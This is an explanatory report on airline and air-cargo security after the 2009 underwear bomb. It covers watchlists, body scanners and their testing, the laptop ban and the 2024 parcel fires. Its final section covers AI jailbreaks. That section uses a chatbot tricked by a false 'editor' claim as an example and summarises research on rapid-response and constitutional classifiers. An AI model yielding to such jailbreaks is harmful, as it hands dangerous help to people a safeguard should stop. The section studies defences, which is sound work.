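The government could have stopped Abdulmutallab without new equipment. His father had met American embassy officials in Nigeria because he feared that extremists were influencing his son, who planned to go to Yemen. The embassy recommended putting Abdulmutallab on the No Fly list, which bars people from boarding. Staff at the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center, which compiles information on suspected terrorists, decided that they had only enough evidence to add him to a general database. The checks on airline passengers did not use that database.

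The Center said that the State Department's message had not identified the father as the source. This omission mattered because a father who reports his own son is unusually credible. But the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) found that analysts did not think the rules let them give extra weight to reports like his anyway.

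The committee counted 14 failures. The State Department did not revoke Abdulmutallab's visa, which it would probably have found with a more flexible search of its own records. The CIA did not circulate a key report until after the attack. An FBI analyst could not open relevant files because of a mistake in her computer profile. Many analysts focused on the Yemeni group's threat to Americans in Yemen and paid less attention to the danger to the United States itself. A separate White House review (2010) also blamed human errors and "systematic breakdowns".

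According to *Homeland Security* (Larence and Lord, 2010), a GAO statement to Congress, placing the bomber on the No Fly list would have kept him off the plane. If he had been on the less strict Selectee list, he would have had extra screening, perhaps including a pat-down. If the State Department had revoked his visa, American officers at the airport would have recommended that he not board.

The committee acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight. Officials told it that the reports on Abdulmutallab were among thousands of others, and that other threats had seemed more urgent. Broader watchlists also cause problems for people who are not on them. GAO had found in 2006 that tens of thousands of travellers were having trouble at airports or borders because their names resembled names on the watchlist.

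Abdulmutallab was easier to catch than most bombers because his father had reported him and embassy staff had asked for him to be barred. Better use of the watchlist would probably have stopped him, but it would not stop a bomber whom nobody had reported. The case for searching passengers more thoroughly therefore did not depend on how the agencies had handled Abdulmutallab.

### From 878 scanners to 1,800

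TSA began testing body scanners in October 2007, more than two years before the underwear bomb. In the first trial, at Phoenix, passengers picked for secondary screening could choose a scan instead of a pat-down (Elias, 2010, *Changes in Airport Passenger Screening Technologies and Procedures*). At the end of 2009, TSA had 40 scanners in use at 19 airports and had bought another 150. The economic stimulus law of February 2009 provided some of the money for the next batch.

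In June 2009, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have banned the use of body scanners for routine screening. A year later, after the attempted bombing of Flight 253, Senator Bennett introduced a bill to require them. Neither bill became law, but the attack had made the scanners much easier to defend in Congress.

Napolitano announced that the government would speed up the purchases. As of March 2010, TSA planned to have 1,800 scanners by 2014, enough for 60 per cent of the checkpoint lanes at larger airports. It also decided to use the scanners for primary screening wherever it could. This may have mattered more than the extra machines, because when scanners were used only for secondary screening, a bomber with no metal on him would usually have passed the metal detector without being sent to a scanner.

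By October 2010 TSA had 385 scanners at 68 airports, almost ten times as many as at the end of 2009. It could make such a large purchase this quickly only because it had already chosen the machines, ordered some of them and found part of the money. It had no suitable machine ready to buy after the liquids plot.

None of these machines would have screened Abdulmutallab, because they were all at American airports. By November 2010 only a few foreign airports used body scanners, and many of those used them only for flights to the United States. The American shoe rule also applied only at American airports.

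### Whether a scanner would have found the bomb

In October 2009, two months before the attack, GAO reported that TSA had not assessed whether terrorists could hide weapons or explosives in ways that its screening machines would miss. Larence and Lord repeated the criticism in January 2010 and wrote that, without such an assessment, it was unclear whether a scanner would have detected Abdulmutallab's bomb.

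TSA replied that it had finished testing the scanners in working conditions at the end of 2009, before it began the main rollout. The results are classified, but officials said the tests had included explosives in different places on the body and that the scanners had performed as well as a pat-down. When GAO testified again in March 2010, after seeing preliminary information from TSA, it still could not tell whether a scanner would have found the bomb.

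In October 2010 TSA replaced its pat-down with a much more thorough one, partly because of attempted aircraft bombings. If the old pat-down was not good enough at finding hidden explosives, a scanner that only matched it may not have been good enough either. But the scanner took about 20 seconds to produce and read an image, compared with two minutes for a pat-down, so TSA could use it on far more people.

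TSA also had not compared the costs and benefits of its original plan or the larger one. Each scanner cost about $170,000 before installation and training, but needed three full-time staff, who together would cost about $370,000 a year by GAO's estimate. Over a scanner's expected seven-year life, its staff would cost about 15 times as much as the machine. GAO estimated that staffing the additional 922 scanners would cost up to $2.4 billion over that period.

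The US Department of Transportation then valued preventing a death at about $6 million. At that value, the extra scanners would have had to save around 420 lives in seven years to justify their cost, including the purchase price, compared with about 290 people on board Flight 253. This rough calculation leaves out the time passengers spend being scanned and the wider economic damage from an attack, which could be very large. The first 878 machines would also have stopped or deterred some of the same attackers, so only part of the benefit would have come from the extra ones.

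TSA said that the department's rules did not require a cost-benefit analysis and that two other studies, an estimate of lifetime costs and a comparison of the scanner with alternative measures, gave equivalent information. But TSA had completed the comparison in 2008, two years before it doubled the order, so the comparison could not have shown whether doubling was sensible. GAO (2009) had recommended weighing costs and benefits for all of TSA's new checkpoint technology, and that recommendation was eventually closed as implemented.

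In 2012 TSA lowered its target to 1,250 scanners because it was moving low-risk travellers into PreCheck lanes, where screening was lighter, and in 2013 it returned to 878. GAO's *Advanced Imaging Technology* (2014) counted about 740 scanners at almost 160 airports in March 2014, and cited an earlier audit that found some scanners were idle much of the time. The attack certainly made TSA install scanners sooner, but there is less evidence that TSA needed twice as many.

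### Privacy and X-rays

The first scanners produced an image of the passenger's body without clothes, which an officer had to look at. Critics called this a virtual strip search. TSA put the officer in a room out of the passenger's sight and banned phones and cameras there. The machines blurred faces or whole images, and TSA said the manufacturers had disabled the functions for saving and sending pictures.

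Passengers who objected to the scanners could ask for a pat-down, but after October 2010 this involved much more intimate touching. John Pistole, then the head of TSA, admitted to Congress that the new pat-down was more invasive but said he did not intend to change it. Anyone who refused both the scanner and the pat-down could not fly. Some Americans thought the pat-downs violated their constitutional rights, according to PBS's *Drastic Changes in Airport Security After 9/11 Stir Controversy*.

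One kind of scanner, the backscatter machine, also caused a dispute about health because it used weak X-rays that bounced off the body. The other kind used millimetre waves. TSA said that one backscatter scan gave a passenger as much radiation as two minutes of flying. In April 2010 several scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, wrote to the White House that this comparison could be misleading because the dose was concentrated in the skin. TSA and the Food and Drug Administration answered that independent measurements had shown the risk to be minuscule. The agencies had better evidence on the size of the dose, but the dispute didn't apply to millimetre-wave scanners, which used no X-rays.

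The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, challenged the scanners in court. In July 2011 the D.C. Circuit ruled that they did not violate the Fourth Amendment, but that TSA should have let the public comment before making them a primary method of screening. TSA had treated the move as a change to its internal procedures. The court let TSA keep using the scanners while it took public comment. TSA did not issue the final rule until March 2016, more than six years after the attack and long after the machines that had caused most of the controversy were gone.

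### Software replaces the officer

In July 2011 TSA began installing the automatic software that scanners still use. It shows officers only a generic outline, so TSA no longer needs an officer in a separate room to look at images of passengers' bodies. In 2012 Congress required the software on all the scanners, and TSA extended the deadline to June 2013.

Rapiscan, the company that made the backscatter machines, could not get its privacy software ready in time. In January 2013 TSA ended that part of Rapiscan's contract, and by the end of May the last of TSA's 250 or so backscatter machines had left American airports. The reason TSA gave was the missing software, though some people assumed it was the radiation. TSA had not announced any doubts about whether the machines could find a bomb.

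The software improved privacy for almost everyone because officers no longer looked at the images, but it raised more false alarms than the officers had. In laboratory tests, false alarms were more common for overweight people and for people wearing turbans or wigs. Some passengers were therefore patted down more often.

The public cannot tell whether the software also made the scanners better or worse at finding explosives. GAO compared the two versions but left the result out of its public report because the government considered it secret or sensitive. In November 2010 Elias reported that automatic detection was not yet reliable enough to replace human observers, but TSA began installing it eight months later. The software may have improved quickly, or TSA may have accepted a somewhat weaker search because of the complaints.

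Representative Bennie Thompson thought that TSA could have avoided much of this. In 2014 he said that it had not adequately considered privacy before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on almost 1,000 machines, according to Nextgov's *GAO* (2014). TSA had thought about privacy before 2009, as the separate rooms and blurred faces show. But the attack made it difficult to wait, and the agency bought machines that needed someone to view the images when an automatic version was only a year or two away.

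### How TSA tested the scanners

For a scanner to stop a bomber, the machine must mark the hidden object and the officer must then find it. The real success rates are secret, but in a hypothetical case where the machine succeeded nine times out of ten and the officer eight times out of ten, they would stop 72 per cent of bombers. GAO found in 2014 that TSA judged the scanners' effectiveness by laboratory tests, which measured only the machine.

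TSA required airports to test officers with regular drills using dummy bombs, but about half of the airports with scanners reported no drills on the scanners between March 2011 and February 2013. When staff tested officers with items hidden on a person, they used metal detectors about four times out of five. Headquarters looked only at the share of drills each airport passed, so a manager could get a good score by running a few easy ones.

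GAO recommended that TSA enforce the drill requirement and analyse the results. TSA instead cancelled the requirement in May 2014, saying that the drills took a lot of work and did not produce meaningful data. That was probably true of drills run in this way, although better ones might have been useful. TSA did accept another GAO recommendation, and included officers' performance when it tested the next generation of scanners.

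The laboratory tests were also limited because the testers did not try to hide the objects cleverly, as a terrorist presumably would. TSA and the department's inspector general did hide objects cleverly in covert checkpoint tests, but TSA ran those tests to look for weaknesses, not to rate the machines. In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock weapons or explosives past officers in 67 of 70 attempts. In one case an alarm sounded, but the officer who searched the tester still missed the device. Those results covered checkpoints in general, so they do not show how much the scanners contributed to the failures.

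### A scanner bought on eBay

In 2012 a group of American computer scientists bought a surplus Rapiscan Secure 1000 on eBay. TSA used this backscatter model from 2009 to 2013. RadSec's *Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner*, the team's own summary of the project, calls the work the first rigorous evaluation of a body scanner to be independent of both the manufacturers and the government.

In *Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner*, Mowery, Wustrow and colleagues (2014) tested a scanner by acting as two kinds of attacker. The scanner did well against naive attackers, who simply hide an object under their clothes. The researchers concluded that it gave only weak protection against adaptive attackers, who adjust their methods to the scanner. They got knives, guns and simulated explosives past it, and also found ways to attack its software and hardware.

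The TSA said that most of its equipment was not on general sale and that it used its own software and settings. The researchers' machine did differ from those at airports, so some of their methods might have failed there. They also worked in a laboratory, where they could make as many attempts as they liked. A terrorist without a scanner to practise on would have to test his method at a real checkpoint, where one mistake could lead to his arrest.

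But the researchers needed only public information and a machine that anyone could have bought. Their main findings also concerned how backscatter X-rays form an image, which new settings could not entirely change. TSA had already removed the machines when the study appeared, so publishing it posed little danger to airports. The study does not show how millimetre-wave scanners would perform against the same sort of attacker, because the team did not test one.

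The study makes the gap in TSA's testing much more serious. The Secure 1000 would have done well in a test with carelessly hidden objects, and that result would have been accurate for naive attackers. But al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen had a skilled bomb-maker and a strong interest in how airport security worked. A more useful test would have let capable people study the machine for a few months and then counted how many of their hidden objects it missed. Mowery and colleagues did roughly that, five years after TSA began using the machines.

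### The redesigned bomb of 2012

In the spring of 2012, al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen gave an improved underwear bomb to a man who had agreed to blow up an airliner bound for the United States. He was an informant working with Saudi intelligence, and he handed the bomb to his contacts. The FBI was already examining it when the Associated Press revealed the operation on 7 May. Officials said the bomb contained no metal and its makers had tried to correct the faults of the 2009 version. The officials did not know whether a body scanner would have detected it.

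The group had gone back to underwear bombs even though the United States had installed hundreds of scanners since the group's last attempt. It may have thought the new design could get past them, but more likely it expected the bomber to board somewhere that did not scan passengers, as Abdulmutallab had done.

Pistole said in 2013 that the bomb used an explosive that TSA had not yet set its equipment or trained its dogs to detect. Thanks to the informant, the agency had a chance to correct this before anyone carried the bomb onto an aircraft. It had learned about Reid's and Abdulmutallab's bombs only after the men tried to set them off in flight.

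## Printer cartridges, laptops and powders: rules from 2010 to 2018 and the cargo fires of 2024

Ten months after the attempt on Flight 253, the group that had supplied the bomb tried to destroy two aircraft without putting anyone on board. It sent two printers, each containing a bomb, from Yemen to Chicago as air freight. Freight does not go through the passenger checkpoint, so the body scanners TSA was buying that year could not have found the bombs.

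### The printer bombs of October 2010

Saudi intelligence learned of the parcels and gave other governments the tracking numbers. On 29 October 2010 officials found one bomb in Dubai and the other at East Midlands airport in England. British police knew which parcel to search but cleared it at first, and they looked again only after hearing what their colleagues in Dubai had found. The U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) rule *Enhanced Air Cargo Advance Screening (ACAS)* (2025) adds that the bombers wanted an explosion over the United States and that the bombs had already travelled on several flights. Routine checks had therefore missed both bombs.

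The United States immediately stopped all cargo from Yemen, Salon (2010) reported. On 8 November, ten days after the discovery, Janet Napolitano extended the ban to cargo from Somalia. Her order also kept high-risk cargo off passenger aircraft and banned toner and ink cartridges of 16 ounces (about 450 grams) or more from carry-on and checked bags, Department of Homeland Security officials told a Senate committee. The cartridge ban also applied to some inbound freight. Britain had introduced similar rules shortly after the plot was discovered, according to CNN (2010).

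The cartridge limit was very narrow. The bombers had sent the cartridges as parcels rather than carrying them as passengers, and they could have hidden the next bomb in some other product. Officials did have a good reason for the limit, because nobody knew in early November whether more bombs of the same design were on their way. It also inconvenienced few people, since few fly with a pound of toner. But these are better reasons for a ban of a few weeks than for a permanent one. The embargo on Yemen and Somalia was broader because it applied whatever a parcel contained, but it didn't stop bombs posted from anywhere else.

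In November the group's English-language magazine put the cost of the operation at $4,200 and boasted that the West would have to spend billions of dollars on new security. This was propaganda after a failed attack, but the reasoning was sound, because attackers gain something when a cheap plot leads to an expensive rule, even if their bomb does not go off.

### Cargo data before loading

A more useful change took almost eight years. A 2003 rule already required airlines to send American officials details of their cargo, but on most long flights the deadline was four hours before landing. An aircraft from the Middle East could be over the Atlantic before the officials knew what it was carrying.

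In December 2010 CBP and TSA started a voluntary programme, Air Cargo Advance Screening, in which companies sent some of this information before loading the plane. The agencies expanded it in October 2012 and made it compulsory in June 2018. GAO's *Air Cargo Advance Screening (ACAS)* (2018) states that the rule took effect the day it was published, but CBP planned to be flexible for the first 12 months, according to Air Cargo News' *US implements ACAS cargo security requirements*.

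For each shipment, companies had to give the names and addresses of the sender and recipient, a description of the goods, the quantity, the weight and the waybill number. CBP compares these details with intelligence and law enforcement records. If something looks wrong, its officials can ask for more information, order closer screening or forbid the airline to load the parcel.

Unlike the cartridge limit, this works the same way whatever product the bomb is in. CBP notes that the 2010 parcels were going from the Middle East to American synagogues and that the bombers addressed them to historical figures. An official who saw that combination might well have stopped the parcels. But the combination is easier to spot in hindsight, and a more careful bomber would have used the name of a real customer.

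Officials can also use data only to choose which parcels to examine, and someone still has to find the bomb. From July 2021, a standard from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, required countries to screen all cargo on freighters, as they already did on passenger aircraft. The same month, GAO criticised TSA's testing of a CT scanner for parcels, according to the security news site HSToday. TSA could not use live explosives in a working warehouse, so it relied on the manufacturer's test kit to show that the images were as good as those in the laboratory.

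But TSA had not shown that a good result with the kit meant the scanner would find a bomb. TSA told GAO that the government's Transportation Security Laboratory had certified the kit's performance, but the laboratory said it did not certify test kits. More than ten years after the printer plot, the government was collecting much better information about parcels, but GAO found that the TSA office responsible for assessing cargo risks did not directly receive CBP's data on shipment trends.

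### The laptop bomb on Flight 159

On 2 February 2016 a bomb in a laptop blew a hole in the side of Daallo Airlines Flight 159 soon after it left Mogadishu, the capital of Somalia. The explosion killed the bomber, but the pilots landed the plane, which probably survived because it had not yet reached its cruising height. Al-Shabaab, a Somali group allied with al-Qaeda, claimed responsibility.

Somali officials released camera footage that appeared to show airport workers handing the laptop to the bomber after he had passed through security. If so, better passenger screening would not have stopped him, and the airport would have needed to search or vet its own staff.

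The United States restricted laptops more than 13 months later. At 3 a.m. in Washington on 21 March 2017, TSA told airlines that passengers on certain flights could no longer take electronic devices larger than a smartphone into the cabin, and gave the airlines 96 hours to comply. The Department of Homeland Security's *Q&A* (2017) cited the attack on Flight 159 in Somalia and the October 2015 bombing of a Russian airliner over Egypt, and said that terrorist groups were trying to smuggle explosives in consumer goods. The delay suggests that newer intelligence prompted the ban and that the department cited Flight 159 mainly as an example it could discuss in public.

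The ban covered direct flights to the United States from ten airports, which the Department of Homeland Security's *Fact Sheet* (2017) lists as Amman, Cairo, Istanbul, Jeddah, Riyadh, Kuwait, Casablanca, Doha, Dubai and Abu Dhabi. More than 250 airports had direct flights to the United States at the time. Besides laptops, passengers had to check in tablets, e-readers, cameras and portable games consoles. They could keep their phones with them because TSA had weighed the risk against the inconvenience.

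American officials had already tried a lighter measure. After July 2014, security staff at foreign airports routinely asked some passengers to turn on their devices before flying to the United States. In 2017 the department evidently no longer thought this was enough at the ten airports.

The *Q&A* includes the question of why the ban would not continue indefinitely, like the limit on liquids. The department answered "See above", referring readers to a statement that the rules would stay until the threat changed. Further down, it said the ban would be in effect indefinitely.

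### Why the American and British lists differed

Britain announced a similar ban the same day on direct flights from six countries: Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Tunisia and Turkey. The American list covered eight countries, according to Reuters' *U.S. Bans Large Electronics on Flights From 10 Airports in Middle East* (2017). Four of them were also on the British list, and the other four were Kuwait, Morocco, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

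Lebanon and Tunisia had no direct flights to the United States, so the American rule had nothing to restrict there. It is harder to explain why the British rule left out Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Doha, which all had many flights to Britain. Neither government published its reasons. Britain may have trusted the screening at these three airports more, or the intelligence may have concerned only American targets.

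Some critics suspected that the US government wanted to hurt the Gulf airlines. American carriers had complained for years about the subsidies these rivals received, and no American carrier flew directly from any of the ten airports. But Britain's ban affected British airlines too, so the British government had no such commercial motive. The basic threat was therefore probably real, although this does not show why the Americans added the Gulf hubs.

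Whatever the reason, the difference left an obvious alternative route. A passenger could take a laptop into the cabin from Dubai to London, and again from London to New York. Another search in London would have given officers a second chance to find a bomb, but the first flight would have been just as vulnerable as before.

### Batteries in the hold

Moving laptops into checked luggage had some advantages. Many airports had better explosives detectors for suitcases than for cabin bags, and a bomber could not handle a device in the hold during the flight. But the Lockerbie bombing had shown that a bomb on a timer could explode in the hold without anyone handling it.

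The ban also created a safety problem. Flight Safety Foundation's *U.S. Restricts Electronic Device Carry-Ons from 10 International Airports* (2017) pointed out on the day of the announcement that more devices with lithium batteries would end up in checked bags. These batteries sometimes overheat and catch fire. In the cabin, somebody is likely to notice the smoke, and the crew can cool the device with water. But nobody can reach a device in the hold, and the automatic extinguishing system may not stop a battery fire.

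Regulators already knew about this danger. In April 2016 ICAO had stopped airlines from carrying lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft. In April 2017, two weeks after the laptop ban, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that passengers keep their devices in the cabin where possible. Later that year, after American tests showed that a battery fire in a packed suitcase could overwhelm the extinguishing system, the FAA urged ICAO to ban large electronics from checked bags, where another part of the American government had ordered passengers to put them.

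It is hard to say which risk was greater. Battery fires are much more common than laptop bombs, but most do not bring down an aircraft. The extra fire risk was probably low because the ban applied to a small number of flights for a few months. It would have mattered far more if the United States had extended the ban to Europe, as John Kelly, then secretary of homeland security, was considering.

The department also planned to test more luggage for explosives after it arrived in the United States, before returning it to passengers. This could protect a connecting domestic flight, but not the overseas flight that had brought the luggage.

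### From a ban to a screening standard

On 28 June 2017 Kelly announced stricter security for every flight to the United States, affecting about 280 airports in 105 countries and an average of 325,000 passengers a day. "We cannot play international whack-a-mole with each new threat," he said, according to Good Morning America. The measures included closer screening of passengers and their electronic devices, and tighter security around aircraft. The ten airports under the cabin ban could have it lifted by adopting them.

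The department did not publish the details. Fortune (2017) reported that a European airline official said the United States had suggested testing for traces of explosives, using more dogs and checking the backgrounds of airport staff more thoroughly. The staff checks were particularly relevant to Flight 159. Airlines that did not meet the new requirements could still face restrictions on electronics.

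*U.S. ends airline laptop ban* (Los Angeles Times, 2017) reported that the ban was over at all ten airports by 20 July. It lasted four months, whereas the limit on liquids was still in force almost 20 years after its introduction. Britain lifted its own restrictions more gradually, as individual airports and airlines met its conditions.

Laptops and liquids were treated differently partly for technical reasons. TSA had lacked a practical detector for liquids in 2006, but in 2017 airports could already swab a laptop for traces of explosives. Airlines also worried about losing business-class passengers, who often pay at least double the average fare and want to work on the plane. That gave the airlines a strong incentive to pay for better screening. No group of customers nearly as valuable to them cared as much about carrying liquids on board.

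A ban on a named object such as a laptop is quick to introduce and easy to enforce, because anyone can recognise the object, but it also tells an attacker exactly what to avoid. The June measures required security staff to look for explosives in any electronic device, including the phones that the ban had exempted. The public cannot easily tell whether an airport meets such a standard, and even an official cannot see whether a swab would have found a well-sealed bomb. Dependable testing is therefore much more important for a detection standard than for a ban, and GAO's work on body scanners and parcel scanners gives reason to doubt that TSA always did this testing well.

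### The Sydney plot and the powder rule

On 15 July 2017, five days before the American laptop ban ended, Khaled Khayat brought a bomb to Sydney airport. He had put it in the luggage of his brother Amer, who was flying to Abu Dhabi and apparently knew nothing about it. An Islamic State organiser had sent the parts from Turkey as ordinary air freight. Khayat took the bomb home, apparently because the luggage was over the airline's weight limit.

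Police learned of the plot later that month from a foreign intelligence service. On 29 July they arrested Khaled and another brother, Mahmoud, who by then were also working on a device to release poisonous gas. In December 2019 an Australian court sentenced Khaled to 40 years in prison and Mahmoud to 36. Lebanon, where Amer had landed, held him for about two years before a court acquitted him.

Air cargo security had failed to find the parts on their way to Australia, and the finished bomb never reached passenger screening. Hawley had hoped the liquid rules would force a group's bomb expert to come to the airport. In Sydney the group did not need an expert in the country, because it sent the builders parts by freight and instructions from abroad.

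The main change for passengers was an extra check on powders, which TSA officials linked to the Sydney plot. From 30 June 2018, eleven months after the arrests, TSA required airlines flying to the United States to have containers holding more than 350 ml of powder examined separately. If officers could not establish that a powder was harmless, the passenger could not take it into the cabin. On the same day, Australia began limiting each passenger on international flights to 350 ml of inorganic powders, such as salt, but exempted organic ones, such as baby formula and ground coffee.

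The American version falls between a ban on an object and a detection standard, because officers choose what to examine by material and size, but passengers can keep whatever passes a test. Most people with a large tub of protein powder are delayed a few minutes and keep the tub. The liquid limit would have been much less annoying if TSA had been able to design it this way in 2006.

The powder rule addresses only a small part of the Sydney plot. It would not have stopped the parts from reaching Australia, and it targets loose powder in a container, whereas the plotters had hidden their explosive in a household appliance. It may still help against a bomber who tries to carry the ingredients separately. Neither government had repealed its rule by 2025.

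### The parcel fires of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 a man in Vilnius, Lithuania, sent four parcels containing home-made incendiary devices, massagers and body-care products, according to the indictment described in Daily Baltic's *Court begins reviewing recordings in DHL incendiary parcel case* (2026). Two were going to Britain by air with DHL, and two to Poland by lorry with another courier, DPD.

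The first parcel caught fire at Leipzig airport in Germany early the next morning, shortly before workers were due to load it onto a plane. On 21 July a second burned inside a lorry in Poland, and about a day later a third burned in a DHL warehouse in Birmingham. The fourth device failed, and police recovered it. Nobody died, but at least one device had flown to Britain before it ignited.

In August 2026 Philippe Bauer, a DHL security director, told the court in Vilnius that the Leipzig fire had nearly happened in the air. The plane should have left at 5.30 a.m. but was late, and the device went off at 5.43. "We were lucky," he said, as quoted in BNS's *Nagrinėjant padegamųjų siuntų bylą apklaustas vienas DHL vadovų* (2026). He also testified that DHL had X-rayed its parcels but missed the devices. He said the company's precautions had been inadequate and that it had since tightened them.

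In 2024, dangerous parcels went through the air cargo system unnoticed for at least the third time, after the printers in 2010 and the parts for the Sydney bomb. The authorities had a tip about the printers, but they learned about the 2024 parcels from the fires.

Lithuanian investigators say that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, organised the attack. Russia has denied involvement. Polish prosecutors said in 2024 that the group had also been testing a way to send such parcels to the United States and Canada, which would explain why the American authorities reacted so strongly to fires in Europe. Organisers abroad recruited people for individual tasks through Telegram and personal contacts, and paid them in cryptocurrency. Many of the recruits were socially vulnerable.

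Five men, citizens of Lithuania, Russia and Ukraine, are on trial in Vilnius and have pleaded not guilty. One told the court he had not known he was working for a terrorist group. Investigators have identified at least 16 people in the wider case, but say the organisers are in Russia and beyond their reach. On 14 October 2026 the court began going through the case documents and records of the defendants' questioning, according to Lrytas' *Vilniaus apygardos teisme pradėta garsinti DHL padegamųjų siuntų bylos medžiagą* (2026). It does not appear to have reached a verdict by early December.

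In March 2025 someone sent two parcels with GPS trackers through a Ukrainian postal service, allegedly to help saboteurs study its routes. Prosecutors called this preparation for a later attack. In August 2026 a German court in Stuttgart sentenced one man to a year and three months for espionage and acquitted two others, according to Associated Press' *Ukrainian convicted of espionage in Germany gets prison as 2 others* (2026). Because a tracker is harmless in itself, scanning these parcels for explosives would have given no reason to flag them.

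### What American customs now asks

Six weeks after the fires, on 30 August 2024, CBP responded by publishing a list of extra information that it recommended companies send before loading cargo for the United States. It made much of this information compulsory on 21 November 2025, 16 months after the fires. The rule took effect the day it was published, before the public comment period, although CBP had met regularly with the industry beforehand. In January 2026 CBP restored some legal citations that it had deleted by mistake, without changing the requirements (U.S. Customs and Border Protection, 2026).

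For every shipment, companies must now provide the recipient's e-mail address and phone number, the place where the goods were packed or collected, and the name and address of whoever will physically receive them. The other new requirements depend on the sender. If a body that CBP recognises has already approved a company's security, that company's registration number is usually enough. CBP expects this to cover most filings.

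People who walk into a shipping outlet with a parcel have to show photo identification, and the carrier sends the details to U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP). For occasional senders, companies must also report the shipping cost and the internet address of the device used to arrange the shipment. If the sender has hidden this address with a privacy tool, the company is supposed to obtain the real one or refuse the parcel. CBP acknowledges that such tools have legitimate uses, but says that internet addresses are harder to fake than names. It is phasing in enforcement.

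These rules would probably have drawn attention to the Vilnius parcels if the parcels had been going to the United States, since officials could have seen that the sender had little or no shipping history. But the same is true of a student posting a birthday present. The recruits could also have shown genuine identity documents, and a person with no criminal or intelligence record would not match anything in CBP's files. To catch the parcels, officials would have had to order closer screening of a great many innocent ones too, and the scanner would have had to do better than DHL's.

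Identification is more useful after an attack, because it makes the person who handed in the parcel easier to catch. That may discourage some recruits. Landes found that hijackings became rarer as the risk of capture rose, but a hijacker had to take that risk himself. The organisers of the 2024 attack could stay in Russia and let people they had hired over the internet go to prison. They also sent four parcels in a day and could have replaced any that were intercepted, while a bomber at a checkpoint usually gets only one attempt.

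Sending a parcel also has disadvantages for the attacker, who does not control which aircraft carries it or whether that aircraft leaves on time, as the delay at Leipzig showed. But a freighter has no passengers to intervene, as they did on Flight 63 and Flight 253 by overpowering the attacker or putting out the fire.

The American rule also applies only to cargo bound for the United States, and none of the four parcels was going there. The European Union has its own system for checking data before loading, but it covers goods arriving from outside the Union, so it does not apply to a parcel sent from Vilnius to Leipzig. For shipments like these, Europe still depends mainly on the courier's own checks.

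## Patching AI jailbreaks one at a time

AI companies also have to screen huge numbers of harmless people to find a few dangerous ones. Anthropic, for example, wants its model Claude to answer students' and engineers' questions about chemistry, biology and computer security without helping someone plan an attack. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets the model to give help it should have refused.

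Many jailbreaks work only for a particular kind of request. A *universal jailbreak* is a single technique that works across most of the requests a safeguard should block. Companies worry most about universal jailbreaks because a complicated real-world attack takes many steps, and a person without training would need reliable help with nearly all of them.

### What a company can change

Suppose a puzzle magazine runs a chatbot that gives hints for its weekly crossword but should never give the answers. One reader gets the whole solution by saying she is the editor and needs to check it for misprints. The magazine responds by blocking every message that contains the word "editor". The next reader gets the solution by saying he is a proofreader. The magazine can keep adding job titles to its list, but readers will think of new ones faster than it can. Each addition also blocks some innocent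 messages, such as one from a real proofreader who only wants a hint.

Blocking a phrase is the quickest and narrowest patch. The magazine could instead train the chatbot on examples in which someone claims to have a special job and the chatbot politely declines. The chatbot may then learn that nobody's job entitles them to the answers. But if all the examples involve editors and proofreaders, it may only learn to distrust people in publishing, and a schoolteacher would still get the solution. Training also takes longer, because the company has to check that it hasn't made the model worse at something else.

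Another option is a *safeguard classifier*, a separate model that checks prompts or replies and blocks the harmful ones. The magazine's classifier could block any reply that contains an answer from the list. This would work against the editor, the proofreader and the teacher, because it does not depend on their stories. But if one of the answers is "river", the chatbot could no longer use that word in a hint for another clue. Companies can retrain a classifier without changing the main model, which makes it a convenient place for a patch.

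A company can also ban the user's account, but the technique still works for everyone else, and the banned user may open another account. To make it hard for one person to hold several accounts, Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* proposes requiring identification, such as a passport, from anyone who wants to use a model with advanced knowledge of biology. This would also put off some legitimate users.

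### Learning from a single attack

The crossword example assumes that a patch covers little more than the attack that prompted it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested in *Rapid Response* whether a company could instead block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing one or a few. They were pessimistic about building a defence that would resist every jailbreak from the start, because attackers had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of their release.

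The researchers used six known jailbreak techniques against three language models, the largest of which was OpenAI's GPT-4o. They showed each defence a few successful attacks and then measured how often new attacks got through. Some used the same technique for a different harmful request. Others used a variant of the technique that the defence had not seen, to imitate an attacker who adjusts his method after a patch.

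All five defences the researchers tried used jailbreak proliferation, in which a language model generates imitations of an observed attack aimed at other harmful requests. They generated 1,000 imitations for each technique. The best defence used these imitations and ordinary harmless requests to retrain a classifier that screens prompts before they reach the main model.

Given one example of each technique, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6 per cent on average. It cut the success rate of unseen variants by 93.6 per cent. It refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, so the improvement did not come just from blocking more requests of every kind.

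Another of the five defences, which is closer to blocking a phrase, used a language model to write text patterns that match the observed attacks and their imitations. It also did well against attacks of the same kind, reducing their success more than fifteenfold after one example, but it lost much more of its effect than the classifier did when the attacks changed. So the proofreader problem is real for patches that match wording, but much smaller for a classifier trained on a thousand varied examples. Having more imitations helped this classifier a great deal, while using a more capable model to write them helped less.

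These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose the variants themselves, whereas a real attacker would keep testing the patched system until something worked. A 94 per cent cut is much less impressive against someone who can try a hundred variants in an afternoon. The benchmark also provides little evidence about techniques unrelated to the six, much as a rule about screening shoes does little to stop explosives hidden in drinks.

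The method also has to start with an attack that succeeded. Peng and colleagues assumed that the company could recognise a harmful answer afterwards, even if not in time to stop it. That is reasonable if the company keeps records of conversations and checks them, but by then the user has the answer. Missing the first few cases hardly matters for spam, but it might matter enormously for a weapon. The researchers acknowledged that whether rapid response is good enough depends on how people would misuse a model. If an attack takes months of repeated questions, a patch on the second day could still stop it.

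### Filters based on a written description

Anthropic's researchers tried to rely less on past attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the subjects that the filters should block and allow. For chemical weapons, for example, it allowed explanations of school chemistry and the properties of household products, but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

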